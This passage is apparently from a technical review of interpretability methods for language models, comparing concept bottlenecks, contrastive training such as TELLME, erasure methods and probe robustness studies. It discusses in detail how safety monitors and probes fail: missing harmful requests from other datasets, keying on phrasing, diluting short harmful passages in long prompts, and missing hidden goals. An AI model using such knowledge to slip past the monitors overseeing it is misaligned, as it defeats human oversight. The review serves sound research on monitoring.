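where k combines named concepts, u combines concepts that the model found by itself, and ε is the remainder. A token's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so it is also the sum of three scores, one from each part. If a word scores 10, for example, 6 might come from named concepts, 3 from discovered ones and 1 from the remainder. The division is exact, but the names account only for the first of these numbers.

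To label the text, Madsen and colleagues extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merged them into just over 33,000 concepts. They then trained an annotator that labelled more than a trillion tokens, passage by passage. Their training objective rewards the model for detecting the labelled concepts and for keeping k and u from encoding the same information.

The concept module takes up 4% of the parameters. Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing for training. That comparison can't isolate the bottleneck's effect on performance, because the amount of training also differs. Better evidence comes from families of smaller models that Madsen and colleagues trained with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of computing. The module reduced performance slightly,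 and the reduction didn't grow with scale.

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how the bottleneck changes with scale in four ways: the error in detecting labelled concepts, the overlap between named and discovered concepts, the share of the prediction that passes through concepts, and how well the words that a concept promotes fit its name. All four improved with more computing. Larger models were better at detecting concepts and keeping named and discovered ones apart, while more training text mainly improved the fit between concepts and their names. The measures describe the interface that this training builds, so they don't show whether ordinary models become easier or harder to interpret as they grow.

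The bottleneck also makes only the final step interpretable. It shows which concepts raised a word's score, but the layers below, which compute each concept's strength, are as opaque as in any other model.

### Predicting further ahead

COCA, anchoring and labelled bottlenecks only work with concepts that a person has already named. Some of what a monitor needs to detect, such as whether a user has withdrawn permission for an action, is hard to label in a passage of text because it depends on everything that came before.

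In a small experiment, which its author reported in a forum post, the training objective affected how well a model kept track of such facts. Small transformers moved around a grid and received only the pattern of nearby walls and their own moves, so they had to work out their position from the history. The author trained one model to predict only the next token, two to predict several tokens ahead, and a fourth to predict its own next hidden state. The author then froze the models and trained linear probes to read the exact position.

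The probe's accuracy was about 0.71 for the ordinary model and 0.95 for the models that predicted further ahead. A strong non-linear probe could not recover the position from the ordinary model either, so the information itself seems to have been missing, unlike with TELLME. This is probably because a rough idea of the position is often enough to guess the next token, but errors add up over several steps. When the models were four times as large, the linear probe was less accurate on the ordinary model, and the gap between the two kinds of model grew.

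All the predict-ahead objectives did about equally well. Predicting the next hidden state also made the hidden states much more compact, but the resulting monitor was no more reliable and needed no less compute. The model with the most spread-out states needed the fewest dimensions for its probe. This agrees with the triplet loss results on safety data.

This was a single toy experiment in which every position had an exact label. Predicting further ahead may help less in ordinary text, where much of the later text can't be predicted from any hidden variable. The author also points out that the method doesn't encourage a model to expose something it has an incentive not to represent, such as a hidden goal.

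### Labels, cost and coverage

| Route | Labels used in training | Cost | Concepts covered | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCA | Written reasoning that names and judges the concept | Rewriting the data and retraining; longer answers | Unsafe concepts that the reasoning can name | Four chat models |
| Sparse Concept Anchoring | About 0.1% of examples per concept | Extra loss terms with a schedule, from the start of training | A few, chosen in advance | Autoencoder and small transformer, on colours |
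| Concept layers | None, only concept names | Hours on one processor | 100 in the test | Six-layer text classifier |
| Steerling-8B | Automatic labels on over a trillion tokens | Training a new model; 4% of its parameters | More than 33,000, plus discovered ones | Eight billion parameters |
| Predicting ahead | None, except to fit the probe | A different training objective | Whatever helps to predict the future | Small transformers on a grid |

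The number of labels a method needs is a poor guide to the total effort. Anchoring needs the fewest labels of the methods that learn from concept labels, but it has to start during the network's initial training. A developer who thinks of a new concept later has to train again or search for the concept in the trained network. Anchoring also took 96,064 samples to teach a very simple network to reconstruct colours, which is a lot, as the write-up acknowledges. COCA and concept layers are more practical for most developers because they can start from an existing model, though a concept layer inherits the model's understanding of each concept's name, including its mistakes.

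Only Steerling-8B covers nearly the range of subjects found in ordinary text, and its bottleneck can flag a passage as involving privacy or violence because someone put those words in a library. Labelling a fact such as a withdrawn permission would require the whole conversation, so an annotator that reads one passage at a time can't do it. Predict-ahead training might make such a fact available in the hidden states, but someone would still have to know to look for it and collect labelled conversations for the probe.

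## Does a well-separated concept explain why the model answered as it did?

Contrastive training, anchoring and named units all make concepts easier to find in a model, but an explanation of an answer must also identify what produced that answer. In their 2025 paper on SEER, Chen and colleagues claimed that separated hidden states can do this without external tools, which they argued cannot explain a model faithfully. They wrote that SEER gives "faithful explanations carried by representations synchronously with the LLMs' output". On this view, a hidden state in the violence region shows that violence is part of the reasoning behind the answer.

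The claim in the 2026 version, on TELLME, is smaller, and the phrase "faithful explanations" no longer appears in the abstract or conclusion. Chen and colleagues now aim for models that are transparent and easier to monitor, and define transparency as how clearly people can access and understand a model's thinking, decisions and internal workings. This aim suits their experiments better, since a monitor can be accurate even if it relies on a by-product of the computation. But they still write that the separated states convey the model's thinking process more clearly, so it matters whether the regions help produce the answers.

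### Readable without being used

*Lagged Coupling* (2026) treats a quantity as readable if a linear probe predicts it better than chance. It treats the quantity as causal, or used, if an edit along the probe's direction changes the model's score for an answer more than comparable meaningless edits do. A concept can be readable without being used, because a hidden state contains thousands of numbers and a given answer need not depend on all of them.

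SEER arranges hidden states at the last token of the combined question and answer. The model computes that state only after it has written the whole answer, so the state can't have produced any word of it. TELLME also trains the hidden state at the last token of the question. That state doesn't have this problem, because the model computes the first word of the answer from it.

Another difficulty is that InfoNCE gathers whatever texts the trainers have labelled as alike. If they had sorted the same texts by whether each one mentions a city, the training would have rewarded a region for texts that mention cities. A region for "privacy violation" therefore shows that the model can learn this category, but not that the category affected its answers before or after training. In the grid puzzles that Mondorf and colleagues studied, for example, the model's own grouping differed from the 16 concepts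 that people recognised.

The retain loss adds a third reason for doubt. Its KL term penalises any change in the model's predictions on the concept texts, so the training rewards a model for rearranging its hidden states while giving the same answers as before. One way to satisfy both demands is to attach a tag that has no effect. Suppose that training leaves each original state alone and adds a vector of length t, which is the same for all texts about one concept and at right angles to everything else. If the original states have length r, the cosine between two texts about different concepts becomes

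cos_new = cos_old · r² / (r² + t²).

TELLME training raised the average angle in Llama's safety data from 29.5 to 74.3 degrees. Adding concept tags 1.5 times as long as the original hidden states would be enough to produce the same increase. The InfoNCE loss would be low, and the KL term would be zero if the layers above gave the same output with or without the tags. Layers rescale a hidden state before processing it, so such a long tag would weaken everything else in the state and the upper layers would have to compensate, but the KL term trains them to do so. The published measures of separation can't distinguish a tag that the model ignores from a new arrangement that it uses.

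### What happens in the layers above

Chen and colleagues reply that TELLME changes the model's own weights, so the later layers compute from the rearranged states. A sparse autoencoder that only observes the model does not change its computation. The behaviour of models trained without the KL term supports this reply. Llama's score on GSM8K collapsed after training on branches of mathematics, and models that had learned only to separate safe from harmful texts gave more safe answers.

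These results show that the new arrangement has some effect, but not that the named concept is responsible for it. The collapse on GSM8K is damage, probably from merging states that needed to differ, and isn't good evidence that the model had been solving the problems with the concept "algebra". Training also adjusts millions of parameters at once, any of which could have changed the answers.

The reply is also weakest for the models intended for monitoring, where Chen and colleagues need it most. Those models are trained with the KL term, which rewards unchanged answers. Chen and colleagues drop the term when they want the answers to change, so the evidence that behaviour shifts comes mainly from models trained without it.

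### Tests that could decide

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to check whether a probe has found a concept or merely memorised words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses them for twelve properties of words, such as part of speech. The paper gives every word a random label, with each label as common as in the real task, and trains a second probe to predict it. Selectivity is the real probe's score minus the control probe's score, both on held-out text. If the real probe predicts the part of speech correctly 95% of the time and the control probe predicts the random label correctly 80% of the time, selectivity is only 15 points.

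*Beyond Decodability* (2026) points to a related problem, that a probe for grammatical categories may get the category right by relying on word identity. Violent texts share vocabulary too. A useful control for contrastive training would be to repeat it with an irrelevant grouping, such as whether a text mentions a month. If the regions came out equally compact, their compactness would be evidence only that the loss works.

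Neither kind of control tests whether the model uses a concept. Testing that requires editing the hidden state while the model is running. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues used erasure to do this, in a method they called amnesic probing. They found the direction a linear probe uses to read a property, removed it, and measured how the model's performance changed. The edit has to remove the whole concept and little else. Otherwise, the answer may stay the same because some of the concept survived, or change because the edit damaged other information.

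A swap, also called an interchange intervention, replaces the concept's component in one input's hidden state with the component from another input. The model then continues from the altered state, and we check whether its answer changes to match the swapped-in concept. Tang and colleagues did something close to this when they copied part of a hidden state from an intact prompt into a corrupted one. The advantage over erasure is that a swap inserts a value the model really produces, whereas erasure can leave one that no text would produce.

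*MUtE* describes erasure and swapping as two uses of one mapping. An ideal erasure sends an input and its swapped version to the same point, so applying the erasure for one concept and then reversing it for the other performs the swap. In the slanted example from the start, erasure moved A's (5, 4) and B's (7, 4) to (6, 4). Moving the A example on from (6, 4) to (7, 4) turns it into its B counterpart.

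### An invented example

The following hypothetical models show what each test can distinguish. Each hidden state has two numbers. The first is 4 for texts in the violence region and 2 for other texts. The second is 1 if the user wants help hurting someone and 0 otherwise. A request for help with an attack gives (4, 1), and a request for a bread recipe gives (2, 0).

Three models compute exactly these hidden states but differ in the layers above.

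| Hidden state | Model that refuses if the first number is over 3 | Model that refuses if the second number is over 0.5 | Model that refuses if either condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack request, (4, 1) | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Bread recipe, (2, 0) | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| Attack request, first number erased, (0, 1) | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |
| Attack request with the recipe's first number, (2, 1) | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |
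| Recipe with the attack request's first number, (4, 0) | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |

A probe on the first number detects violence perfectly in all three models, and a control task would give them identical scores. The models also give the same answers to the two original requests. But the explanation "it refused because the request was violent" is right for the model that depends on the first number and wrong for the model that depends on the second.

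Erasing the first number changes the answer to the attack request only in the model that depends on violence alone. The other two still refuse, so erasure can't show that violence is enough to make one of them refuse. Replacing the recipe's first number with the attack request's does show it, because that model then refuses a harmless request. The state (4, 0) could also arise naturally, for instance when a student asks about a battle, so the difference between these models would matter to users.

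The same test could be applied to a TELLME model. A researcher could take a harmless request, shift its hidden state from the mean of the safe region to the mean of the violence region, and see whether the model refuses. For comparison, they could apply a shift of equal length in a random direction. If a model trained with the KL term answered as before in both cases, that would suggest the region marks the concept without affecting the answer.

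### A measure that needs no edit

Wang and colleagues developed a cheaper measure, which they call Concept Energy. For each token they compute the gradient g of the next-token loss, which records how the loss would change if each number in the hidden state changed slightly. They then find the share of the squared gradient that lies in the k directions from which a probe reads the concept:

π = Σ |Uᵀg|² / Σ |g|²,

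where the columns of U are those directions and both sums run over tokens. Random directions would receive a share of k/d on average, where d is the number of dimensions. The logarithm of π divided by k/d, to base 2, shows how far the concept's share exceeds this. Concept Energy is that value for the real task minus the value for the control task.

Six concepts need five directions. In a state of 4,096 numbers, five directions would receive 0.12% of the squared gradient by chance. If they received 0.49%, about four times as much, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio would be 2.

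Wang and colleagues followed twelve properties through the training of two small Pythia models, with 410 million and one billion parameters. From the 64th training step onwards, about 90% of the measurements in the larger model were positive, so ordinary concepts that a probe can read tend to lie where the model's predictions are sensitive. But sensitivity did not follow the probe's success. For parts of speech and broad noun meanings, Concept Energy peaked early and then fell, while the probe could still read the concept well. The peak also came before the steepest rise in the probe's score for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one.

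Concept Energy describes only tiny changes to a hidden state, so it can't replace swapping one hidden state for another. It would still be a quick way to check whether the model uses TELLME's regions, since regions it doesn't use would receive almost none of the gradient.

### How much erasure leaves behind

The erasure test depends on removing the concept completely. LEACE, the standard linear method, stops linear probes from detecting the concept, but a language model's layers are not linear and may still detect it. In *MANCE*, Avitan measured how much of the concept survives by training a new non-linear probe on the erased states. The tests covered sycophancy, gender and safety in 13 language models (39 settings), always at the middle layer. For each setting, Avitan also tracked a control concept that the edit should not change, such as profession when the target was gender.

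The table shows how many percentage points the new probe's accuracy stayed above that of always guessing the most common label. Each average includes only the settings where accuracy on the control concept fell by no more than the stated amount.

| Method | Control loses at most 1 point | Control loses at most 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38 settings) | 18.6 (39) |
| LEACE and covariance matching | 9.6 (30) | 8.9 (38) |
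| MANCE++ without its restriction on direction | 5.7 (20) | 10.0 (32) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (38) |

Covariance matching removes the largest difference between the spreads of the two groups. It would help in the earlier example, where harmful and harmless texts had the same mean but lay along different diagonals. LEACE leaves that difference unchanged.

MANCE++ performs both of these steps before Avitan's cycle of small edits, which move only along directions in which natural hidden states vary. It trains a new probe every eight rounds, because removing the most obvious trace of a concept can expose another.

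The three concepts differed greatly in how hard they were to remove. Linear methods were enough for sycophancy. Gender was the hardest, because it correlates with profession. MANCE++ reduced the probe to guessing in 3 of 13 models when the control could lose only one point, and in 12 of 13 when it could lose five. An erasure test on gender would therefore mean little with LEACE alone, because if a model gave the same answers afterwards, its later layers might still have recovered gender from the non-linear traces.

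MANCE makes the test more feasible for concepts like these, and offers a practical answer to the theorem behind COCA, under which clean non-linear erasure would be destructive. But Avitan used only probes to measure what the edit removes and what it preserves. Those measurements don't show what the model would answer from the edited states, and a different probe might recover more than Avitan's small network did.

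Even complete erasure at one place can miss a concept that has already spread. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, showed this in image classifiers, with pairs of pictures that differ in one cue, such as the water behind a bird. At each layer in turn, they replaced the hidden states at the cue's location with those from the picture without the cue. They scored the result as

W = (s − s′) / (s − s₀),

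where s is the score of the predicted class for the original picture, s₀ its score for the picture without the cue, and s′ its score after the replacement. If s is 6, s₀ is 2 and s′ is 3, then W is 0.75, and the replacement has undone three-quarters of the cue's effect.

In early layers, replacing these states undid most of the effect. In deeper layers, the information had spread to other locations, and W eventually fell and stayed low, although the cue still influenced the prediction. Language models can also move information between positions. Editing the last token at a layer 80% of the way up could therefore leave the answer unchanged either because the model never used the concept there or because the concept's influence had already reached the answer by another path. Testing several layers and token positions would help to distinguish these two explanations.

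### Where reading and use come apart

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truth probe already known to be related to behaviour. They gave Gemma-2-9B factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and had it write "True" or "False". A sparse autoencoder approximated the hidden state as a sum of features, so each feature contributed to the probe's score roughly its strength times the match between its direction and the probe's. They ranked the features by that match and, separately, by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to each one.

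The two rankings had little in common, though they overlapped far more than chance would predict. Of the 16 features that matched the probe best, 2 were also among the 16 that most affected the answer, compared with 0.02 expected by chance. The top 200 of each ranking shared 22 features, compared with 2.4 expected by chance.

Tiwari and colleagues then removed groups of features and counted how often the answer flipped.

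| Features removed | Full dataset | Five resamples (average) | Held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13–27% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| High in the probe's ranking only | 6% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Removing the features that ranked high only for the probe changed the probe's own reading much more than it changed the answers, as expected of features that are readable but little used. The gap between these and the shared features is wide on the full dataset but narrow on the held-out half (12.2% against 8.5%), so the separation between reading and use is a matter of degree. Removing 16 shared features changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. These features push the model towards saying "True", regardless of the facts.

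The result covers only one model and one probe, but it bears on TELLME because Chen and colleagues judge the regions by how well simple probes work on them. Even when a probe's direction affects the model's behaviour, most of the probe's signal can come from features that don't affect it.

A hidden state can also influence a model's answer without being readable. A function vector is a compact vector extracted from a model working on example tasks, and adding it to the hidden state makes the model perform the task. *Steerable but Not Decodable* describes function vectors that did this reliably although standard decoders couldn't read the answer from them. A non-linear probe, checked with a control task, recovered 5 of 10 such cases, but no decoder tried could read the other 5. A monitor that triggers only when a hidden state enters a readable region could miss such a computation.

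*Causality ≠ Invariance* compares function vectors with vectors chosen for stability. For the same concept, function vectors from open-ended questions were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice questions, while other parts of the model represented the concept in much the same way in both formats. The attention heads (components that move information between positions) that kept a concept's representation consistent were mostly not those that drove the task, although the two sets lay in similar layers. This counts against the idea that a consistent region explains the answer.

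### Steering vectors and 950 concepts

*Behavior Is Not Representation*, by Shukla, is the largest of these comparisons. Shukla reasoned that if a steering vector for a concept encodes that concept, then the sparse autoencoder feature for the concept should be among the features that best match the vector. Shukla tested 950 concepts from a general benchmark and a security benchmark, using four ways of making steering vectors and five layers of Gemma-2-2B. In all 20 combinations of method and layer, the expected feature was among the top 20 matches at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

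Vectors computed directly from the hidden states seemed to match some features well, but mostly those for formatting and syntax. Vectors from gradient training changed the model's behaviour most, yet they were almost at right angles to the features for their concepts. So a vector can push the output towards a concept without resembling the model's apparent representation of it.

The steering vectors may work through something other than the concept, or the autoencoder feature named after the concept may be the wrong standard to compare them with. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) supports the second explanation to some extent. In two Gemma-2 models, most features either responded to a concept in the input or promoted it in the output, and only a few did both. Selecting features by their effect on the output nearly tripled the steering scores of autoencoder features on AxBench, the general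 benchmark that Shukla also used. If the expected features were mainly ones that detect a concept in the input, we would not expect a vector that promotes the concept in the output to match them.

On either reading, the direction that signals a concept need not be the one that produces it. TELLME's contrastive loss acts on the hidden states of texts that contain a concept, so it concerns how the concept is detected. Only editing the hidden states can show whether the resulting region also promotes the concept in the output.

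### Leakage in named units

Concept bottlenecks can have these problems too, because of leakage, where a named unit carries information beyond its concept. Suppose a bird classifier has a unit for red wings that gives 0.9 for one red-winged species and 0.7 for another. Both values mean that the wings are red, but the next layer can use the difference to tell the species apart. A person who corrects the score to 1 removes that information.

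Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, measured how often correcting a concept makes predictions worse in models with an additional unlabelled channel. An earlier paper had proposed that leakage should be harmless if the unlabelled channel carries everything relevant that the concepts miss, and if information about a named concept stays in its own unit. Verghese and colleagues proved that correcting a concept can still increase the average error by any amount, even when the first condition holds as closely as one likes and the second holds exactly.

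They then trained classifiers on photographs of 200 bird species, using 80 different sets of 50 concepts. For each classifier they corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders.

| Training | Change in loss after correcting all concepts | Largest average loss increase along the way | Orders with a harmful step |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a loss for full correction | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% |
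| With an added loss for each single correction | Not compared here | 0.0004 | 51.4% |

A correction step is harmful if it leaves the average loss higher than with no corrections. In the first row, correcting everything helped a little, but almost every order of corrections included a harmful step. The added loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse, reduced this to about half the orders, and accuracy stayed at about 78%. Harmful steps were more common when the concept list left out more of what the task required.

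The individual harms were small and occurred in image classifiers, not language models, but the likely mechanism is general. The classifier learns from particular combinations of concept scores and unlabelled information, including errors, and a correction produces a combination it has never seen. Steerling-8B also mixes named and unnamed information, so the same test would be worth running on it. TELLME offers less of a guarantee than either design, because its answer doesn't have to pass through the regions.

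### Concepts defined by what changes the answer

Another approach is to start from the model's behaviour and look for the concepts that account for it. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues) illustrates this with a model that reads short biographies and judges whether each person earns a six-figure salary. The model tends to answer yes for lawyers and doctors and no for painters and teachers. For occupations in between, such as accountants, it answers yes more often for men than for women. These four kinds of behaviour depend on two concepts, occupation and gender.

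A concept is the causal differentiating concept between two behaviours if swapping in another input's value for it turns one behaviour into the other for at least some inputs, and swapping any other concept never does. Occupation distinguishes the behaviour for lawyers from the behaviour for painters, while gender distinguishes the two behaviours for middling occupations. A probe could read gender from a lawyer's biography just as easily, but swapping it there would change nothing, so the model uses gender in only some of the texts where a probe can read it.

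Researchers don't need to label occupation or gender in advance. They group the inputs by the model's output, for example by its probability of saying yes, and train a small layer on top of the model to turn each final hidden state into a few numbers, z. One part of the training makes z predict the behaviour. The other part is a kind of contrastive loss. For each pair of behaviours k and l, the method guesses a shift δ that changes only one of the numbers, samples several inputs of each kind, and minimises

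min over pairs (i, j) of |z_j − z_i − δ|²,

where input i shows behaviour k and input j shows behaviour l. The minimum matters, because the method requires only that some pair of inputs differ in a single concept. InfoNCE, by contrast, pulls together every text with the same label. Goyal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this recovers the true concepts except for their order and scale.

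They tested the method on artificial data with two or three hidden factors mixed in several ways. The values it recovered had an average correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 with the true factors, compared with 0.60 to 0.86 for two similar methods without the contrastive part. Those two methods nearly always kept all the information about the factors but mixed the factors together.

The labels here come from the model's own behaviour, so the objection that trainers impose their categories doesn't apply. If violence made no difference to whether a model refuses, there would be no reason to include it among the concepts. But the guarantee depends on each concept having a pair of behaviours that it alone separates. The invented model that refuses for either violence or intent fails this condition if the only behaviours are refusing and answering, because changing either number can turn an answer into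 a refusal.

Goyal and colleagues accept that nobody can verify the assumption for a real language model. They applied the method to refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, using harmful requests, harmless requests, and harmless requests that look harmful. The swaps in their definition take place in an idealised model of the concepts, and the training uses only inputs and the resulting behaviour. A researcher would still have to swap the recovered concepts inside Llama and check whether its answers change to find out whether its refusals depend on them.

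## Does the structure hold for inputs and concepts the training did not cover?

A region that a model uses is still of limited value to a monitor if it exists only for texts like those in the training set. In daily use, requests come in other styles and lengths, and some involve kinds of harm that nobody listed. In the 2025 paper, Chen and colleagues wrote that they "theoretically prove" that separating concepts improves a language model's ability to generalise, or do well on inputs outside its training set. The main text of the 2026 paper makes this claim mostly about monitoring, but its appendix still says that the language model itself generalises better.

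### What the theorem covers

Both papers rely on the theorem mentioned in the comparison of the five losses. Chuang, Mroueh and colleagues (2021) proved it in *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport* for classifiers that give each concept a score and pick the highest. With high probability, the error rate on new texts is at most M + (L/τ) V, plus a small term for chance variation in which texts were used for training.

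M is the share of training texts with a margin of τ or less. A text's margin is the score of its correct concept minus the highest score of any other concept. If a text about violence scores 5 for violence and its next-highest score is 3 for bias, its margin is 2. A negative margin means the text is misclassified.

V is the average k-variance of the concepts. K-variance measures the distance between two random groups of one concept's hidden states when the states are paired as closely as possible. If hidden states were single numbers and the groups were {0, 4} and {1, 6}, the best pairing would match 0 with 1 and 4 with 6, for an average distance of 1.5. In the theorem, each group has as many states as the concept has training texts.

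The Lipschitz constant, L, is the most that the margin can change per unit of distance, so when L is large, a small difference between texts can change the classifier's answer. With TELLME's 16,000 safe and harmful pairs, the allowance for chance is about one percentage point at 95% confidence.

Chen and colleagues report that Llama's k-variance fell by about two-thirds in training, but they call their estimate a proxy and don't define it. Its values are below a thousandth, and two groups of different texts could hardly match that closely in a model where concepts were 12 units apart on average. The estimate must therefore use a different scale from the theorem, so only the proportional drop is informative.

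A lower V tightens the bound only if L does not grow enough to offset it. If training only shrank every hidden state to a third of its length, V would fall by two-thirds, but the classifier would need weights three times as large to give the same scores. That would triple L and leave the bound unchanged.

Chuang and colleagues prove that if a classifier gets every text right by a margin of at least τ, then L is at least τ/D, where D is the distance between the two closest concepts, measured by pairing their states as in the k-variance. The term (L/τ) V is therefore at least V/D, the spread relative to the gap. In Llama the average distance between concepts more than tripled, so this lower bound probably fell. But L may be far above τ/D, and Chen and colleagues assume that it is constant. Computing L exactly is intractable for large neural networks, but for a linear probe with two concepts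 it is just the length of the difference between two weight vectors, so Chen and colleagues could have checked the assumption there.

Even with L under control, the theorem covers less than the 2025 paper implies. It limits how often a classifier confuses the listed concepts. Chen and colleagues apply it to language models by treating the whole model as such a classifier, but it doesn't limit errors in predicting the next word. The new texts must also come from the same source as the training texts, so a low bound on BeaverTails pairs applies only to other BeaverTails pairs. The theorem also treats the layers that produce the hidden states as fixed. TELLME adjusts those layers to bring its training texts together, so V is meaningful only on texts not used in training. Chen and colleagues don't specify which texts they used to measure it.

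The theorem has some empirical support in its original setting, image classification. Chuang and colleagues trained one network on correctly labelled pictures and another on randomly labelled ones. Both classified their training pictures perfectly, but the first got 12.9% of new pictures wrong and the second 89.7%. Margins divided by the k-variance distinguished the two networks, but ordinary margins hardly did. Compactness can therefore be a useful sign of how well a classifier will do on new data from the same source.

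### Results beyond the training examples

Chen and colleagues present gains on CoLA (grammar) and SiQA (social common sense) as evidence that TELLME helps with more general tasks. In both cases the training and test examples came from the same dataset, so the results don't measure how well the method works on data from another source. The SiQA gain is only about six more correct answers out of 2,224 questions.

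The CoLA gain is larger, almost seven points, but the baseline is weak. The original Llama scored 69.13%, the same as a model that always answers "grammatical" would score on the public validation set, where 721 of the 1,043 sentences are grammatical. The original Llama probably did this, so the gain shows only that the model learned something about the task from training.

The best evidence of transfer comes from the Qwen3-VL models, which were trained on pairs of images and text but also became safer on text-only questions from other datasets, though the kinds of harm were similar to those in training. These results cover only the models' answers, so they don't show whether the hidden states for text-only inputs also fell into separate regions. They may also partly reflect the possible increase in refusals discussed earlier.

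Chen and colleagues use a pair of texts to argue that hidden states group by behaviour rather than shared words, but this evidence has a further weakness. One text is a refusal that mentions "violence" and is labelled "safe", and the other is a violent answer with a harmful label. The loss therefore pushes them apart whatever feature the model uses to distinguish them. The refusal begins "I do not condone", so a model that had learned only to recognise refusals would give the same result. A better test would use harmful answers without violent words and harmless answers full of them.

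### Probes on data from another source

Researchers have run tests of this kind on probes in unmodified models. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish between harmful questions from BeaverTails and ordinary instructions from Alpaca. They then tested the probes on harmful requests from two other datasets, HarmBench and AdvBench, and on harmless instructions from Dolly.

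| Model | Same source (%) | HarmBench (%) | AdvBench (%) | Dolly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5 | 29.0 | 41.7 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.2 | 10.5 | 12.1 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 99.6 | 21.0 | 36.2 | 87.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100.0 | 16.5 | 21.7 | 79.2 |

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so the probe on Llama-3.1-8B missed 71% of HarmBench. Larger models did no better.

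Wang and colleagues then tested what the probes had learned. They had a language model rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones with the same grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A Llama probe trained on HarmBench labelled 79% of these rewrites as harmful. When they rephrased the same harmless requests in a different style, the probe labelled only 2% as harmful, so it had evidently learned how the requests were phrased. The probes also flagged 40 to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Yet the models themselves, asked directly whether a request was harmful, were right at least 96% of the time on HarmBench and AdvBench. The models could recognise harmful requests, but phrasing gave the probes an easier way to fit the training data.

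TELLME's data is better controlled in one respect, because its safe and harmful pairs both come from BeaverTails, so differences between datasets can't reveal which is which. But Chen and colleagues drew every monitoring test from the same dataset as the training examples, and the probes in the table also looked nearly perfect in that setting.

Clean clusters can also reflect the source of the texts. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B questions that called for deduction, induction or abduction (inferring the best explanation). The three types formed separate clusters four-fifths of the way up the model, the depth TELLME uses, and a probe there identified them with 100% accuracy. But each type came from its own benchmark, so a probe for the source benchmark was just as accurate.

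When Sahoo and colleagues removed the influence of source, number of answer options and answer length from the hidden states, accuracy fell to chance. This test is inconclusive, because removing the influence of source also removes any real difference between the types of reasoning. Their steering test doesn't have that problem. Pushing hidden states from one cluster towards another restored 40.0% accuracy, compared with 31.7% for random directions, but that difference is well within chance. Researchers need several sources for each concept to separate the concept from its source.

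### Changes of task and length

According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Levinstein and Herrmann found that earlier probes for truthfulness failed on negated sentences, which suggests that the probes tracked something correlated with truth rather than truth itself.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct, and varied how much the training data differed from the test data. The table shows the results for a simple probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. A score of 1 means the probe ranks answers as well as possible, and 0 means chance.

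| Training data for the probe | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Several other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| No probe, only the model's own probability for its answer | 0.57 | −0.01 |

On short answers, every probe trained on other data did worse than the model's own probability, which needs no training. On long answers, the probes performed almost at chance. But when Stacey and colleagues trained new probes on each dataset, those worked well. The hidden states still contained the information but represented it differently in different datasets. For example, in two dimensions, correct answers might lie to the right of wrong ones in one dataset and above them in another.

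The choice of layer can matter more when a probe is trained on a different task from the one it is tested on. A probe on Llama's last layer scored 0.54 on short answers when trained on the same dataset, compared with 0.63 for the middle layer. When trained on several datasets from a different task, the last-layer probe scored −0.14 and the middle-layer probe 0.35. Chen and colleagues found that TELLME's target layer hardly affected monitoring, but they compared layers only on data from the training source.

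A probe can fail just because a prompt is longer than the ones it was trained on. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Those trained on short prompts failed on long ones, partly because averaging over tokens dilutes a short harmful passage. Suppose a passage of ten tokens scores 5 per token and every other token scores −1. The average is 2 in a prompt of 20 tokens, but −0.94 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, which counts as harmless. Kramár and colleagues instead take the highest-scoring token for each of several learned detectors and add up the results. This improved detection in long prompts, but they also needed varied training data, and they did not fully solve the problem of jailbreaks and conversations with several turns. TELLME reads only the last token, so it could also miss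 a passage in the middle of a long conversation.

Some probes still work when the inputs change. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested probes that detect when a model has confused which of several parties in a text has which obligation. It trained each probe once, then changed the vocabulary, the surrounding prose or the number of competing facts. In all six models, the probe remained better than the model's own confidence under each change, by an average of 0.100. These probes may have held up better than others because the task was artificial and only one thing changed at a time.

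The results for harmful requests also improve with more varied training. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, trained probes on 12 of 13 collections and tested them on the one left out. For HarmBench, a probe on Llama ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one 81% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 29% that Wang and colleagues report, because a probe can rank requests fairly well and still have its threshold in the wrong place. So some of the collapse may come from a badly placed threshold and from training on a single source.

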